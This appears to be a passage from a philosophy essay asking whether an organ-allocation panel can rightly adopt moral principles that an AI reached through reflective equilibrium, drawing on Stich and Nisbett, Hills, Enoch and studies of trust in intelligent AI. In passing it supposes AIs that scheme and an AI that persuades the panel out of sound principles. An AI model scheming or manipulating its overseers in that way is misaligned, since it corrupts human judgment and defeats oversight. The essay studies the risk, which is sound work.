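Bentham's Bulldog would first require strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming. The AIs should also have stable preferences that change only for good reasons, be willing to keep revising their values, and be good at philosophy, perhaps in the opinion of professional philosophers. They should already have made good decisions where less was at stake, such as in running a company. These conditions are sensible, but most of them test the AI on matters that people can assess. An AI could meet them all and still reach an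 equilibrium around A when B is right.

Reflective equilibrium can also lead two careful people to different principles, or one person to different principles depending on the order in which they consider the arguments. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, T. M. Scanlon replies that even if someone else has searched conscientiously for an equilibrium, we needn't conclude that their principles are justified, or even that they are justified in accepting them. He says we should find where their reasoning diverged from ours and ask who made the better decision at that point. This is good advice when two people disagree, but if two AIs reached A and B because they disagreed about a verdict on 4,000 interacting transplants, no person could tell which had decided better.

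Kauppinen and Hirvelä suggest that the search for equilibrium may be the best available way to understand moral beliefs and be able to justify them to others, rather than a way to show that they are true. If so, the benefits go mainly to whoever does the reflecting. An AI that reaches A by reflection may understand A very well, but the ministry that adopts A understands it no better than before.

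The panel and the AI could each seek an equilibrium and then compare results. Rawls hoped that people with different religions and philosophies might support the same political principles, each for their own reasons. If the panel favoured A after weighing the arguments it could follow, and the AI favoured A after weighing everything, each conclusion could support the other, provided that the panel reached its own first. But the panel's contribution would come from its reasoning about A, not from the hard verdicts.

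### Relying on the equilibrium of experts

Stich and Nisbett (1980), in *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning*, looked for a standard better than each person's own equilibrium. They began with an objection to Goodman's account of justified rules. Many gamblers believe that a number becomes more likely the longer it fails to come up. They bet accordingly, and would probably endorse the rule if someone stated it. Stich and Nisbett also found the rule in a logic textbook from 1874. Because the rule fits the gamblers' practice, Goodman's account seems to make it justified.

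Their other examples include experiments in which people looked at results like these:

| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 581 | 83 |
| Untreated | 287 | 41 |

The figures provide no evidence that the treatment does anything, because the recovery rate was 87.5% both with and without it. Many people still conclude that it works, since most treated patients recovered.

Stich and Nisbett grant defenders of Goodman that these people would often change their minds if someone explained the mistake, but point out that people can also be argued out of a correct rule. They made a few people doubt that coin tosses are independent by arguing that heads and tails must even out in the long run, so extra tails have to follow a run of heads. They stopped before fully converting anyone. A persuasive AI might do the same to the organ panel, so a principle that survives discussion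 with the AI isn't necessarily a good one.

Stich and Nisbett then considered counting a rule as justified if it fits the reflective practice of the relevant experts. This gives the right result for the gamblers, because experts on probability reject their rule. But someone could say, perhaps foolishly, "The experts reject this rule, but it is justified and they are wrong" without contradicting themselves. That would be impossible if "justified" meant "accepted by the experts". Stich and Nisbett therefore ended with a looser account, on which calling a rule justified means saying that it fits the reflective practice of whichever people the speaker thinks appropriate. They accepted that some disputes about whose judgment counts may then have no rational solution, and may depend on power, personality and historical accident.

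Conee and Feldman (1983), in *Stich and Nisbett on Justifying Inference Rules*, object that this looser account faces much the same difficulties as the accounts it was meant to replace. If a gambler regards other gamblers as the right authorities, the gambler's rule appears to count as justified again.

Stich later gave up the expert standard as well. Stich (1988), in *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity*, argues that a community of experts could come to accept absurd rules, for instance under the influence of an ideology. Defining experts as the people whose inferences are justified would avoid this, but the definition would then assume what it was supposed to explain. Stich's objection is to the idea that being in equilibrium is what makes a rule justified. It does not refute the weaker claim that the experts' equilibrium is good evidence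 for a rule.

For the ministry, the experts could be people or AIs. Specialists in medical ethics can reflect on principles A and B and on any case they can assess, and their agreement would be valuable. But they can't assess the schedule, so they can't use its verdicts to choose between A and B. If the ministry named the AI as the expert, and expert acceptance were what made a principle justified, A would be justified by definition because the AI accepts it. A panel member who protested that A was unfair to older patients would then be contradicting themselves, which is absurd. If the AI's acceptance of A is only evidence, the panel again needs a reason to think the AI is reliable. Experts on probability can point to casinos, which make money from people who trust the gambler's rule, but there is no similar evidence to support the AI's judgment of A.

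### Accepting a moral principle on authority

Even if the panel had excellent evidence that the AI was reliable, some philosophers would object to the panel adopting A on the AI's word. People commonly defer to others about medicine or the weather. Deferring about right and wrong seems odder, at least when the other person is thought to be a better moral judge but is no better informed about the facts.

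Alison Hills explained the oddity in 2009 by distinguishing moral knowledge from moral understanding. In one of Hills's examples, Eleanor wonders whether eating meat is wrong, asks a reliable friend instead of thinking it through, and accepts the friend's answer that it is. She may now know that eating meat is wrong, but she doesn't understand why. To understand, she would have to be able to give the reasons in her own words and apply them to new cases. Hills thinks people need this understanding to act well and to justify their actions to others. An official who adopted A because the AI favoured it could follow the rule, but couldn't explain it to someone who had waited twelve years or recognize when to make an exception.

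Sarah McGrath has considered another explanation, that people can't easily tell who the moral experts are. They have to use their own moral judgment to choose one, and if it is poor they may choose badly. Better evidence of an AI's reliability would solve this problem, but Hills's objection would remain even if the AI were known to be perfect.

Defenders of deference reply that moral decisions affect other people. David Enoch argued in 2014 that someone who refuses to defer to a better judge may expose others to a greater risk of wrongdoing to preserve their own moral independence. Suppose a voter has supported several wars and later come to think each one unjust, while a friend opposed them all. When the government proposes another war and the friend opposes it, the voter has good reason to oppose it too, even if the war still seems justified to the voter. Paulina Sliwa pointed out in 2012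 that people often ask friends for moral advice, for example when they are too involved in a situation to judge it well, and that nobody thinks worse of them for it.

Enoch's argument is persuasive for a ministry, whose duty is to treat patients fairly, not to develop its own moral understanding. But the voter knows the friend is reliable because the voter eventually saw that the friend had been right in each earlier case. The panel could get similar evidence about choices between two patients if its members sometimes disagreed with the AI and later changed their minds, but it will never be able to look back on a schedule and see that the AI was right.

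Under a compromise known as epistemic heed, people keep reasoning for themselves while paying close attention to what a superior AI concludes. They form their own view, compare it with the AI's, study the AI's reasons, and treat any disagreement as a sign that they may be mistaken. Defenders argue that exercising judgment is part of living well, so the effort is not wasted even if obeying the AI would give an equally correct answer, much as people go for a walk although driving would be faster. The proposal was designed for a perfect superintelligence. The organ panel has more reason to keep its judgment in practice because its AI may be wrong.

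Heeding the AI works better for principles than for schedules, because people can study a one-sentence principle but not the reasons for a schedule of 10,000 patients. The panel might never have thought of B's exception if the AI hadn't found the situations that raise it. Once it has, the members can consider a rule that leaves a group of patients with almost no chance, try it on small examples, and talk to the patients concerned. If they then accept B, they do so for reasons they understand, and it doesn't matter whether the AI was reliable, just as the truth of a theorem doesn't depend on who suggested it. But if the reasons they can understand don't favor either A or B, only the AI's verdicts on the hard cases can decide between them, and the panel has to defer to the AI or toss a coin.

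### Inferring an AI's morality from its intelligence

People may also defer for a bad reason. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett ran nine studies with 3,895 participants to see whether people assume that a more intelligent AI is more moral. Participants read short descriptions of an imaginary AI or, in some studies, a man called Tom. In some descriptions, experts had found the AI or Tom to be very intelligent or very unintelligent. In others, a breakthrough suddenly made a very unintelligent AI or Tom superhumanly intelligent. In the main studies, the descriptions of intelligence gave no information about morality.

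Participants rated the more intelligent AI as more moral and did the same for Tom. In one study that described a breakthrough, the effect was considerably larger for the AI.

"More moral" could just mean better at understanding moral rules, which takes intelligence. Myers and Everett therefore defined intelligence in three of the studies as only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. They asked separately about moral competence, such as knowing what people consider wrong and predicting harm, and moral motivation, such as wanting to help others and treat them fairly. Higher intelligence raised expectations of both, with a larger effect on competence but still a substantial one on motivation. After the breakthrough, ratings of the AI's motivation rose by about 1.1 standard deviations, compared with about 0.6 for Tom. Trust in the AI rose by about as much as its rated motivation,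 while trust in Tom hardly changed.

When Myers and Everett asked directly how a leap in intelligence would change the AI, participants expected it to become both more trustworthy and more dangerous.

People in the United Kingdom gave these ratings to imaginary characters, knowing little about them except their intelligence. The ratings don't show that anyone would accept a principle like A from a real AI. Bentham's Bulldog expects people to ignore AIs whose moral conclusions differ from their own, as they mostly ignore experts on questions that observation can't settle. The ratings and this prediction are compatible if people generally trust a clever AI but stop when it tells them something unwelcome. In that case, their trust would offer little protection against an AI that shares their prejudices.

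The inference from intelligence to morality also has some basis. Myers and Everett cite evidence that more capable AI systems currently tend to agree more with human moral intuitions. They attribute this mainly to developers' efforts to train the systems to behave well, so it could change if developers put in less effort. The organ panel's members might see the AI's obvious skill at handling 10,000 records and wrongly assume that its moral reliability is also high. In the calculation about A and B, that kind of assumption is enough to turn even odds into 11 to 1 after ten verdicts, although nobody has learned anything about how well the AI weighs a long wait against ten years of life.
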